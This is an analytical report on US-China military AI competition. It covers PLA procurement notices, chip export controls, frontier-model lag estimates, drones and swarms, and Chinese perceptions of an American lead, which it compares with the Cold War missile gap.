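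Several requests were for decision-support systems. One would predict the course of "certain types of events", while others would combine news, social media and maps to help commanders follow major events in China and abroad and plan a response. For tactical use, the PLA wanted a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA is especially interested in decision-support software because it distrusts its own officers' judgment.

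The PLA made many requests for ways to find ships and submarines. It asked for algorithms that could recognise a submarine from sonar data, make three-dimensional images of small underwater objects and help torpedoes home in on their targets. It also sought the background data that such tools need, including records of normal shipping traffic, underwater noise, salinity and temperature. Much of this data is also useful to fishermen and weather forecasters, but the researchers assumed a military or security purpose because the PLA was the buyer.

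For its space work, the PLA wanted to determine satellites' orbits, detect changes in those orbits and observe satellites in high orbits from satellites in lower ones. The procurement notices were short and hard to interpret. The Chinese word for "target" can also mean any object that a sensor detects, and "algorithm" might refer to ordinary orbital calculations rather than AI. The researchers included the doubtful cases, so the collection probably overstates the amount of AI in the space category.

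The most detailed requests for deepfakes, which are fabricated but realistic recordings or images, described a searchable library of video, audio, pictures and text in at least ten languages. The system would replace people's faces in videos and generate scenes with sound. The PLA also wanted software to detect other people's deepfakes. Another notice was for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet, so not all of this demand concerned foreign enemies.

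The figure of 9,000 military AI requests may mislead readers because some of the requests had little to do with fighting. For example, the PLA wanted cameras and licence-plate readers for its bases, and software that could search a phone's payment records for signs of gambling.

The report is harder to check than the 2021 study, whose contract data was posted online. The RFPs are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues chose not to cite individual documents because of their sensitivity, although they invite readers to ask about sources. They also did not count the requests by task or technique, since many notices were vague or covered several tasks, so readers cannot tell whether "many" requests about submarines means 40 or 400. The collection contains no classified documents, so the absence of major weapons shows only that the PLA does not advertise for them publicly.

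The share of requests that led to contracts can't be calculated from the 9,000 requests and 2,857 awards, because the requests include early statements of intent as well as formal tenders, so one project could appear more than once, and the awards from early 2023 are incomplete. Neither study traces individual requests through to awards.

### DeepSeek and American chips

Since early 2025, most attention has gone to procurement notices that name DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose language models compete with American ones. Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records that year and found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek models and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*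 describes a PLA request for a command system that would use DeepSeek to control a group of unmanned vehicles.

These are requests, but Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* also reports that several defense companies have won contracts to develop AI tools for the armed forces. *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (Baptista and Potkin, 2025) reported that in February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that runs on DeepSeek and drives itself at 50 kilometres per hour on combat-support tasks. Communist Party officials promoted it in press statements as an early example of what Chinese AI could do, but the unveiling does not show that the PLA has bought it.

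Procurement notices could also understate the military's use of DeepSeek. The company releases its models for anyone to download, so an army unit with suitable computers could run one without publishing a tender.

Probasco and colleagues found requests for chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD. Reuters reported, according to TechCentral, that the PLA "continues to use and look for Nvidia chips", including models under American export controls. A tender shows only that the PLA is looking for chips, not that a supplier delivered them. Research papers and patents can be evidence of use, since engineers often name the hardware they used in an experiment. Even confirmed use would not prove that the controls had failed. Washington banned exports of Nvidia's A100 to China in September 2022 (DroneXL, 2025), and Chinese buyers could have acquired the chip legally before then.

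Some evidence suggests that Chinese chips are replacing American ones. The Jamestown Foundation describes a private company that relies mainly on Huawei processors for its AI hardware and has won orders worth tens of millions of renminbi from the PLA and other defense buyers. Reuters found that organisations affiliated with the PLA were seeking and using Huawei chips. But it could not independently confirm a claim that military contractors were shifting to Chinese hardware, or verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen, according to the Taipei Times (2025). At the time, Beijing was pressing Chinese firms to buy domestic technology, so a unit might name Huawei in a tender for political reasons as well as technical ones.

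### Fast experimentation or a list of shortages?

Probasco and colleagues mostly see the requests as a sign that the PLA is pursuing AI energetically. They think it is trying many cheap ideas at once, setting short deadlines to learn quickly what works, and reaching beyond its usual suppliers. They argue that China is backing up its words about AI with "concrete steps in technology acquisition". If even a small fraction of the projects succeed, the PLA could gain useful tools in many areas, having spent little on the failures.

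The same requests can also be read as a list of things the PLA lacks. A navy that could reliably track American submarines would have less reason to advertise for sonar algorithms and basic ocean data. Many of the requests concern weaknesses that Chinese officers and engineers had complained about in their own journals, especially poor data and underwater sensors. Short deadlines may encourage fast learning, but three months is about long enough to adapt an existing commercial product and far too short to develop and test a new combat system. Many notices also require bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which shuts out some of the start-ups that a military looking for new ideas would want.

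These readings are compatible, because militaries experiment most where they have problems to solve. The records support a modest version of both. The PLA has broad ambitions, money for small projects and many willing suppliers, but in many areas it was still looking for basic tools in 2023 and 2024. The records do not show that it already has the capabilities it asked for. The Decoder's headline, *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, describes only an intention. The article's opening paragraph then lists "autonomous decision-making systems" among the things Beijing is experimenting with, although most of the command software in the study is meant to help people decide.

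The American military publishes similar requests. In 2025 the US Navy invited small companies to propose an AI assistant for combining data from different sensors. A Chinese analyst would make the same mistake by taking that notice as proof that American ships carried such an assistant.

Later procurement records could show which reading fits better. If the experiments succeed, the PLA will probably place larger follow-on orders, buy the same product for many units, and pay for maintenance and training. If they fail, it will probably keep seeking bids for the same tools. However, public records could miss a successful project if the PLA moves it into secret contracts.

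### CSET's policy advice

Drawing on these records, Probasco and colleagues at CSET argue that relaxing American export controls on advanced chips would make it easier for the PLA to develop military AI. The requests for Nvidia and AMD chips are good evidence that the PLA wants them, but much weaker evidence of how much a ban would slow it down. That depends on smuggling, existing stocks and how well Huawei's chips can do the same work.

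The same report says that China's short deadlines should encourage the Pentagon to buy technology faster. This is less convincing, because the report does not establish whether the rushed projects produced anything useful. Faster American buying may still be a good idea for other reasons. The report also recommends talks with China about the responsible use of decision-support systems, since either country could misjudge a crisis by relying too heavily on these systems.

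McFaul and colleagues are more cautious about restrictions. They note that most of the private firms and research institutions in their study are not under American sanctions, but they oppose a blanket ban on working with Chinese universities because a ban could damage American science. They recommend judging each organisation on evidence about its military work. Award notices suit this purpose because they identify the winner even when they give little detail about the product.

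## Who is ahead in military AI, and how firmly can anyone say?

The United States leads China in frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date) and in the computing power needed to train them. Its forces also have far more experience using AI in war. China leads by a wide margin in drone manufacturing. There is too little public evidence to rank the two countries on drone swarms, testing or trained staff. An overall score would not make sense either, because the importance of each area depends on the kind of war.

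| Layer | Who is ahead | Confidence | Latest measure | Gap claims it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | United States | High on who leads, medium on a lag of four to eight months | Tests of Chinese models, April to July 2026 | China has narrowed the gap since 2023, but has not closed it |
| Chips and computing power | United States | High | Company spending in 2025 | China trails in advanced chips |
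| Drone manufacturing | China | High for industry, low for military stocks | Expert judgment from 2026, without unit counts | The United States trails in production capacity |
| Swarms and autonomous vehicles | Unknown | Low | Chinese television footage, January 2026 | None |
| Decision-support systems in regular use | United States | Medium | Reports from the 2026 Iran war and PLA exercises | China trails in fielding |
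| Testing and trained staff | Unknown | Low | Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022, analysts' opinions | None |
| Combat experience | United States | High | The 2026 Iran war | China trails in practical use |

### Frontier models

Analysts usually express the gap between Chinese and American models as a lag in months. They score a Chinese model on a set of tests and look up when an American model first did equally well. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index. It finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

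The lag depends heavily on the date of the comparison. A model that Alibaba released in July 2025 scored 145.3 on Epoch's index, slightly above a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from four months earlier. The models that Moonshot AI and DeepSeek released in November and December scored no higher than Alibaba's, so by that measure the lag had roughly doubled. The margins of error, two or three points either way, are also larger than many of the differences between models.

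More recently, in April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cyber operations, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It put the model about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On three public mathematics contests, DeepSeek's model came within three points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a programming test that CAISI had never published, it scored 44 percent, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5.5. A developer can train a model on published questions, deliberately or not, but not on unpublished ones.

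CAISI combines the results with a formula from educational testing. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI rescales ability so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of success. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. But these overall scores don't show that the two models are almost equal in mathematics and far apart in cyber operations.

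Newer Chinese models did somewhat better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched an American model from December 2025 overall, a lag of six months, and one from February 2026 in cyber operations, a lag of four. The British government's AI Security Institute found a similar lag in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, where GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro trail by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for the leading downloadable models through most of 2025. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) also reports a short lag, but it compares downloadable models with closed ones, regardless of country.

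It is less clear whether the gap is growing. CAISI's chart shows it widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected that an index from the company Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant gap, and suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda. However, CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, which makes selective reporting less likely. In the most recent forecast, from late November, Ahmed's (2026) *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* argues that the lag could grow to nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers.

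Headlines that announce a sudden reversal deserve suspicion. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the day after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, but Opus 4.8 was no longer Anthropic's best model. Six days later the British and American institutes published their own results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target in 41 hacking tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, although it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. These few cyber tests don't show how good Kimi K3 is at everything else, but by September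 it had also fallen from third to ninth in Artificial Analysis' general ranking, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

Other reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound tiny. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent in April 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). Bloomberg's research arm put it at 6 percent in July, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent in October. The Stanford figure matches the Arena gap cited in Elbaum's *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (2026), which notes that the gap was 17 percent in 2023. The fall is good evidence that China caught up a lot, but the percentage itself means little because Arena's ratings,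 like chess ratings, have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the percentage without changing which answers people prefer.

### Chips and computing power

American AI companies have much more computing power than most of their Chinese rivals. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on it as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). That comparison exaggerates the gap between the two countries because it leaves out Alibaba, ByteDance and other large Chinese buyers. But the Pentagon and the commission that advises Congress on China both describe Chinese chips as inferior, which also suggests an American lead in computing power.

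None of this measures military computing. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, but a headquarters can run a finished one on a few servers. A chip shortage therefore hurts the PLA mainly by slowing the companies whose models it uses. American policy could also reduce the lead. The Cipher Brief reports that the Commerce Department has cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips.

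### Drone manufacturing

Freymann and Halem write in *The Arsenal of Democracy* (2026) that China's drone industry is outproducing the United States and its allies "by orders of magnitude". Taken literally, that means at least a hundredfold, but they give no unit counts. They also want Washington to spend more on arms production, so the claim supports their case. Still, there is little doubt that China produces more drones. The Chinese company DJI dominates the world market for civilian drones, and its factories could switch to military work in a crisis. The US military relies on expensive drones such as the MQ-9 and has little capacity to replace losses quickly.

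This is the best-supported claim that the United States is behind, but it is mostly about factories rather than AI. Many small drones still need a remote pilot, and civilian production doesn't show how many drones the PLA owns or how well its units use them. Freymann and Halem see a similar problem across the American military, which they think still has its technological edge but is losing the ability to deploy advanced technology in large numbers.

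### Swarms and autonomous vehicles

On September 3, 2025, China paraded uncrewed aircraft, large underwater vehicles and four-legged robots through Beijing. A parade is good evidence that a machine exists, though possibly only as a mock-up, and that the government wants foreigners to see it. Specialists can estimate its size from photographs and sometimes guess its role from its engines and sensors, but they can't see its software. Observers can also miscount. At a Moscow air show in 1955, the Soviets reportedly flew the same bombers past more than once, and American observers counted them again.

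The January 2026 swarm test, in which state television showed one soldier supervising about 200 drones, is somewhat better evidence because it showed the machines at work. But the ratio of drones to people is a poor measure of autonomy, since one operator can run a light show with thousands of drones, each following a route computed in advance. The reported ratio doesn't show whether this swarm could do the harder task of changing its own plan, for example by reassigning targets after losing a third of its drones.

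Defense News cites an analyst in Taiwan who thinks China may have overtaken the United States in AI for swarms, although the same article puts China behind in military AI overall. American progress is also hard to judge. Freymann and Halem warn that programs such as Replicator, a Pentagon effort to field large numbers of cheap autonomous drones, could become "expensive science projects" unless they have a clearer place in war plans. Carlos Perez, the security specialist interviewed by The Cipher Brief, thinks the United States is still learning from what Ukraine has done with autonomous drones. China could be ahead, but a film and one analyst's opinion are not enough to show that it is.

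### Decision-support systems in regular use

American forces already use AI for intelligence and planning, largely through software from Palantir, according to Perez. The Cipher Brief reports that Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on the government's classified networks. During the 2026 war against Iran, AI had "a key role in identifying targets and planning mission packages", Malcolm Davis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told Defense News.

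Davis was commenting from Canberra, and "a key role" could mean many things. The software might have proposed thousands of targets for officers to approve, or sorted images for analysts who then chose the targets. His remark is evidence that American forces used AI in a war, but it doesn't show how often the AI was right or whether the campaign would have gone worse without it.

The evidence of Chinese use is thinner. PLA exercises in 2026 included decision-support systems, and in March the PLA's newspaper described AI in battlefield perception, command and autonomous control. An official military website announced that the frigate Qinzhou was getting an algorithm to cover blind spots in its air defenses, but that could be a trial on one ship. Sophie Wushuang Yi of Tsinghua University in Beijing told Defense News that Chinese researchers say frankly in openly published work that China cannot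 currently close the overall gap in military AI. An American lead is likely but not certain, because the PLA may have secret systems.

The American lead may also be mostly in headquarters with good network connections. According to The Cipher Brief, OpenAI's Pentagon contract provides its models only through the cloud, so troops can't build them into weapons or field equipment. The US Army's project to develop AI for units with poor or no connections is at an early stage. This weakness would matter more against China, which could jam communications and attack satellites on a scale that Iran could not.

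### Testing, trained staff and combat experience

The complaints in Chinese journals about testing standards date from 2020 to 2022 and may be outdated. Freymann and Halem say that PLA officers are largely untested and rarely exercise in realistic conditions.

The United States has similar trouble. Aaron Estes, a former defense and intelligence official who now works for a security company, told The Cipher Brief that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is turning prototypes into systems people trust in operations. That takes clean data, secure computers, clear rules about who may decide what, and connections to older equipment not designed for AI. The complaints show that both militaries have difficulties, but judging whose are worse would require the number of trained operators in each country and the failure rates of their systems in realistic tests.

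Combat experience is much easier to compare. China has not fought a war in over four decades, while American commanders used AI in a large air campaign in 2026. Several analysts have noted that this inexperience makes AI advice more attractive to PLA leaders. It also means the PLA has fewer officers who can tell when the advice is bad.

Davis expects the PLA to learn from studying the Iran war. It will learn less than it would have by fighting, since it won't have the data from American sensors or staff who have had to correct the software under pressure. Chinese drone makers are in a better position. Freymann and Halem write that these companies can use combat results to improve their products, which are in use in Ukraine and the Middle East.

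### How a lead in models can disappear

A military needs far longer than a few months to absorb new software. It has to connect the software to classified data, check its security, test it, train people and rewrite their procedures. The time at which a country fields a new kind of system therefore depends on when its companies have a suitable model and how long its military takes to adopt it:

fielding lag = model lag + (China's adoption time − American adoption time)

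Suppose Chinese models are seven months behind American ones. If both militaries need three years to adopt a new model, China fields a comparable one seven months after the United States. If China needs four years and the United States still needs three, the lag grows to 19 months. If China needs only two years, it fields its model five months before the United States, even though Chinese companies are behind in developing them.

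This is why a lead in models need not become a military lead. But the lead survives if both sides adopt AI equally slowly, so The Cipher Brief goes too far in calling the current lead effectively meaningless because adoption takes years. The lead also matters more in cyber operations, where a specialist can use a new model soon after its release, without fitting it to a ship or retraining a brigade. Elbaum proposes that the Pentagon place liaison staff in AI companies and get exclusive access to breakthrough models before their public release, which would lengthen the American head start. Many other military tasks don't require a frontier model. Ukraine has put AI into drones without being a leading developer of such models.

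Estes argues that the country with the weaker models could still come out ahead, because once models are "good enough", the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster, has better operational data and is more willing to use them. Chinese models may already be good enough for routine staff work. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model in five of CAISI's seven cost comparisons, and the PLA can run it on computers with no outside connection. Distillation may also keep Chinese companies close behind. The Korea Times reported that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of using it aggressively to extract capabilities from American models.

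The other half of the argument, that China adopts AI faster, has much less evidence to support it. The PLA's short procurement deadlines don't prove it, and Chinese officials were still trying to remove obstacles for civilian suppliers in 2026. Yi describes China's official position on military AI as cautious, and other analysts say China is choosing a few areas to focus on instead of expecting to match the United States soon. The argument would be much stronger if regular PLA units in several regions were training with the same decision-support software while American units were still running trials.

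## Do Chinese strategists exaggerate an American lead?

Chinese military writers mostly think the United States is ahead in military AI, and they are probably right. They are less reliable on the size of the lead, because they often cite American plans, tests and even a board-game program as signs of military strength. In October 2021 Nicolas Chaillan, the US Air Force's former software chief, said the race with China was already over. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (Zeng 2025) reports that three authors wrote in a Chinese defense journal that same year that China's own military AI was "relatively lagging behind".

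### Mirror images and the security dilemma

In mirror-image perception, each side sees the other as the one that is ahead or aggressive. The American psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner described it in 1961, after travelling in the Soviet Union and talking with people in Russian. They told him that American leaders wanted war, deceived their own people and could not be trusted, which was close to what Americans said about Soviet leaders. He based this on conversations rather than a survey. Matching views also need not be equally wrong, since two countries can each call the other aggressive when only one of them is.

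The security dilemma explains how such fears can grow even if nobody lies. When one state arms to protect itself, its rival can't tell whether the weapons are for defense or attack, so it arms too. The first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry, and both end up spending more without becoming safer. In an essay for the Hoover Institution from about 2019, Elsa Kania argued that AI could make this worse because it often improves weapons in ways that outsiders can't see. A drone looks the same after a software update, so a military that can't measure its rival's progress may overestimate it.

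Qi Haotian of Peking University thinks the term doesn't fully describe the United States and China. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026), he argues that both countries hope to use the technology to change the status quo in their own favour, not merely to preserve it. If he is right, better information would ease only part of the rivalry, because some of each side's fear is accurate.

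American and Chinese views of military AI mirror each other only in part. Chaillan and the Chinese authors each thought their own side was behind, but official American assessments, like the Chinese authors, put the United States ahead. Zeng also notes that American warnings are mostly about losing the race, while Chinese writers want to narrow a gap.

### What Chinese writers say about American AI

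Zeng studied 140 articles from China's largest academic database, published between 1988 and 2022, with the Chinese words for "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. Ninety of them mention the United States, which comes up more often than all other countries combined. The earliest article, from 1988, cites American decision-support software to argue that China needed "some sense of urgency".

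Few others wrote about the subject until 2015. Interest grew quickly after late 2014, when the Pentagon announced its Third Offset strategy, a plan to preserve America's military advantage with new technology, including learning systems and autonomous weapons. Wang Li, of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, wrote in 2017 that the United States was using the strategy to widen its lead and that China "urgently needs to catch up". Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defense University thought a country could catch up gradually in tanks or computer networks, but perhaps not in AI. "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up," he wrote in 2016.

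The other shock was AlphaGo, a program that beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016. DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, had built it for civilian research. Hu co-wrote an article on its military potential, which became the most cited and most downloaded of Zeng's 140. Kania reports that the PLA's Joint Staff Department also took the victory as proof of how much AI could help with command and wargaming. That conclusion went well beyond the evidence, because Go players can see the whole board and the rules never change, while a commander works with missing and false reports.

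Chinese writers were more divided about Replicator, which the Pentagon announced in August 2023 with a target of thousands of drones within two years. The same month, the US command in the Pacific began using the word "Hellscape" for its idea of filling the Taiwan Strait with drones. In *Crossing a Hellscape*, a study for the US Naval War College, Easton (2026) found that official Chinese sources mocked both. A defense ministry spokesman called Hellscape's American supporters "extremely psychotic", and a leading military outlet called the United States a "paper tiger".

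Many Chinese military experts took the ideas more seriously. They respected the premise of using large numbers of cheap drones, and some proposed responses such as shipborne lasers, better electronic warfare and attacks on American supply lines. The institute's director notes in his summary of Easton's study that the less dismissive readers include people in the defense industry, who could sell some of those countermeasures. Easton's finding that Beijing is uneasy about American drones also suits his employer, the navy that would have to fight in the strait.

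Chinese commentators in 2026 wrote about both American plans for AI and American use of it. In June, five months after the Pentagon issued a new AI strategy, Qi wrote that the United States wanted to deploy AI faster to keep its advantages. He presented this as a policy, not an achievement, and said that both countries had already widely integrated AI into their weapons. The PLA Daily commentator on the Iran war went further, describing AI as in use at every stage of American and Israeli operations, not only in choosing targets and planning missions.

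### Plans mistaken for weapons

Zeng quotes a sentence from a 2020 article in the Chinese magazine *Military Digest* as typical of how Chinese strategists write about the United States. The article lists the Third Offset, a national AI research plan, a roadmap for unmanned systems, new ideas such as drone swarms, and projects for "intelligent missiles" and autonomous aerial refueling. It dates the Third Offset to 2016, although the Pentagon announced it in 2014, and credits the military with a research plan that the White House released. A reader could easily conclude that the American military had put a single, coordinated AI program into effect.

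However, the sentence only presents plans and projects as evidence of a gap, which is a milder mistake than claiming that American units already had these weapons. Hu did something similar when he paired AlphaGo with Deep Green, a Pentagon research project on software to forecast how a battle might develop. He wrote that both had inspired Chinese researchers, but he didn't claim that American commanders were using them.

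Several writers in Bresnick's collection also based their view that the United States was ahead on publicly reported American tests. A test is better evidence of a lead than a plan is, but it doesn't show that the military has fielded the system.

The Chinese response to Replicator seems to have been more skeptical. Easton concludes that the Chinese authorities are probably not convinced that the program has succeeded, so they seem to have treated the Pentagon's target as a goal rather than an achievement. Some Chinese observers see Hellscape as partly a ploy to make China spend money on defenses and lose confidence in an attack on Taiwan. That suspicion makes them less likely to accept American announcements at face value, but it could also lead them to dismiss a program that works.

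### Inflation or a fair reading?

Sophie Wushuang Yi of Tsinghua University told Defense News that Chinese scholars openly admit their country can't yet close the overall gap in military AI. This goes further than saying China is behind, because it suggests China can't catch up for now even if it tries. But her remark sums up the views of many scholars in one sentence.

Other studies also suggest that China is behind. CNA's *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025), from an American research organisation that works for the US Navy, concludes that China has largely lagged behind the leading military powers in autonomous swarm research. Lee, in *Overtaking on the Curve*, reports that most Chinese analysts, and many foreign ones, think the PLA is still far from any revolutionary use of AI. But CNA and Lee also draw on what Chinese experts write, so their findings are not fully independent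 and will repeat any exaggeration by those experts. Tests of Chinese AI models and the American use of AI in the Iran war are better evidence of an American lead because they don't depend on Chinese opinion.

Many of the authors also have something to gain from raising alarm. Wang Li's employer develops military AI, and Kania reports that it had flown a record swarm of 200 fixed-wing drones by May 2018, within a year of his warning. The Jamestown Foundation's *Giving Precision Munitions Eyes and a Brain*, a study of research on target recognition, finds that PLA researchers frequently compare their results with what they believe the Americans have achieved. An engineer who wants money for a guided missile has a reason to say that the United States is already working on one.

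Researchers from a Tsinghua University laboratory claimed that Chinese military AI was "still in its infancy" compared with that of other military powers. This probably exaggerates how far behind China was, and Bresnick, who quotes the claim, suggests that it may be an overstatement. Some of the authors Zeng discusses thought that China trailed Israel and Russia, as well as the United States, in the practical use of AI.

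These authors also tend to judge American AI by announcements and test reports, in which the Pentagon and its suppliers present their work at its best, while they know their own side's paper records and weak sensors from experience. This comparison makes the gap look larger than it is, even without any intent to deceive. Americans make the same mistake in reverse when they complain about the Pentagon's software while quoting Chinese plans.

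Li Hao and Du Yanbo dissented from the alarm, warning in 2022 that reforms based on a vague idea of AI and "maximized imagination" would do the PLA more harm than good, but Zeng found little of this caution in the other articles. Kania (2017) wrote in *Battlefield Singularity* that the PLA feared a "generational gap" with the American military, yet China saw itself as close to overtaking the United States in AI. The two beliefs are compatible, and together they make a better case for funding than either would alone, since few governments will pay to close a gap they consider hopeless.

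### Which programs caused which?

The two governments watch each other closely, but that doesn't show that one country's program caused the other's. The evidence of such a link is much better in some cases than in others.

| Earlier step | Later step | Evidence of a link | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese missiles and battle networks | Third Offset, 2014 | Strong: American defense leaders gave this reason | Russia's military modernization |
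| White House AI reports, 2016 | China's national AI plan, 2017 | Fairly strong: timing, similar contents, Chinese commentary | AlphaGo, lobbying by Chinese companies, earlier Chinese plans |
| The PLA's advantage in numbers | Replicator, 2023 | Strong: the Pentagon gave this reason | The war in Ukraine |
| Replicator, 2023 | PLA articles on swarms and counter-drone units, 2025 and 2026 | Inferred | Ukraine, the Middle East, plans for Taiwan |

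China's 2017 plan is the best-documented case of an American AI policy leading to a Chinese one. Zeng says Beijing "swiftly emulated" two White House reports from the previous year, and cites analysts who found similarities ranging from broad objectives to detailed recommendations. Kania, more cautiously, says concern about Western AI prompted the decision "to some extent". She notes that the head of the Chinese technology company Baidu began lobbying for a national "China Brain" project in 2015, and that the government issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, months before the White House reports. The American documents probably shaped the 2017 plan, but China might well have written one without them.

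The influence also ran from China to the United States. Kania writes that the Third Offset was a response to China and Russia, and that it then intensified the PLA's own modernization. Replicator was just as clearly a response to China. Lau reports in *Is US replicating what China's been doing for a decade* that the deputy defense secretary said it would help overcome the PLA's "biggest advantage", which is mass. Analysts told Lau that China had been doing something similar for ten years. The evidence of American responses to China may look stronger than the evidence of Chinese responses to the United States partly because American officials explain their programs in public, while the PLA seldom does.

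Some programs had little to do with the rivalry. The Pentagon began Project Maven, now a symbol of American military AI, in 2017 to have AI search drone video. It started with drones that played a major role in the fight against the Islamic State. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a team of analysts working around the clock could use only a fraction of the data from a single drone's sensors.

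A perceived threat may also lead a government to write new laws rather than build weapons. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) describes how the American chatbot made Chinese strategists afraid of falling behind and raised fears for the Communist Party's control over information. The government responded with rules on generative AI to protect stability at home.

It is tempting to see an answer to Replicator in the PLA's recent writing on swarms. McCauley (2026), in *Achieving Victory Through Quantity*, describes an article of March 2026 in the PLA's newspaper that argues for winning with very large numbers of drones. Its authors rely on Lanchester's square law, a formula from the First World War era. If each side loses units at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting at it, then

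fighting strength = quality of each unit × (number of units)²

By this formula, 300 drones are nine times as strong as 100 of the same quality, and would destroy them all with about 283 left. The smaller force could match the larger one only if each of its drones were nine times as good. The formula assumes that every drone can find and attack a target, which jamming may prevent. Because the formula is old and widely known, both militaries could have reached the same conclusion from it independently.

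The link is just as uncertain for defenses against drones. The journalist Amber Wang reports in *China's military will need structural change to fend off drone threats* that three analysts writing in the PLA's newspaper in 2025 called for special counter-drone units. Either American swarms or the war in Ukraine could have prompted that call. *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, finds that the PLA has been willing to develop unmanned systems because of what it saw in Ukraine and the Middle East.

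Taiwan gives the PLA another reason to develop swarms, one it would have even if the Pentagon had never announced Replicator. According to CNA, Chinese researchers are working on swarms largely to solve the problem of a possible invasion, including a landing from the sea.

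## Is the missile gap a good comparison for military AI?

The missile gap helps explain how people come to exaggerate a rival's strength, but it is a poor guide to whether China is ahead in military AI. Several habits that inflated estimates of Soviet missile numbers also appear in claims about Chinese AI. The evidence is different because satellites can photograph missile launchers but not software. China is also a far stronger industrial competitor than the Soviet Union was.

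| Point of comparison | Missile gap | Military AI | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interested sources | Air Force intelligence gave the highest estimates, and the Air Force wanted more weapons | Many people who warn about China sell AI or run AI programs | Yes |
| Possible read as probable | Officials quoted how many missiles Moscow could build | Speakers quote China's targets as forecasts | Yes |
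| Public displays | Khrushchev boasted about his missiles | China parades drones, but also says its forces lag | Partly |
| Unlike quantities | Planned American missiles against possible Soviet ones | Civilian models or drone factories against armed forces | Yes |
| Election politics | Kennedy used the gap against the Republicans | Both parties warn about China | Partly |
| Counting | Analysts counted launchers in photographs | Outsiders can't count software | No |
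| Outside testing | Outsiders couldn't test Soviet missiles | Outsiders can test the models China releases | No |
| Rival's resources | Much smaller economy than America's | The world's largest manufacturer | No |
| Decisive number | Missiles ready to fire | None | No |
| Resolution | About four years after the first Soviet test | Still open after nine years | No |

### Habits that carry over

In January 1960, more than two years into the missile scare, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told a House committee that he was now giving it an estimate of what the Soviet Union would probably do. Until then, according to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon had reported how many missiles the Soviet Union could in theory have.

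Claims about AI often involve a similar confusion and rest on less evidence. Projections of Soviet missile numbers at least depended on a judgment about what factories could produce, while Eric Schmidt's 2017 prediction of Chinese dominance used the target dates in a government plan.

People also still compare unlike quantities. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His claim is hard to reconcile with private investment. The article says Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI, while the Chinese developer Zhipu raised about $2 billion. If Wang counted only government money, he left out most American spending.

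The two cases are less alike in their public displays. Khrushchev bragged that Soviet factories "were turning out missiles like sausages", and he told his son that the important thing was that Americans believed in Soviet power. China's parades may have the same purpose. But China also denied that its 2021 glider test involved a weapon, and its 2019 defense white paper said that the PLA lagged far behind the world's leading militaries. Analysts therefore need to allow for the possibility that Chinese statements deliberately understate the country's military power, as well as the possibility that they exaggerate it.

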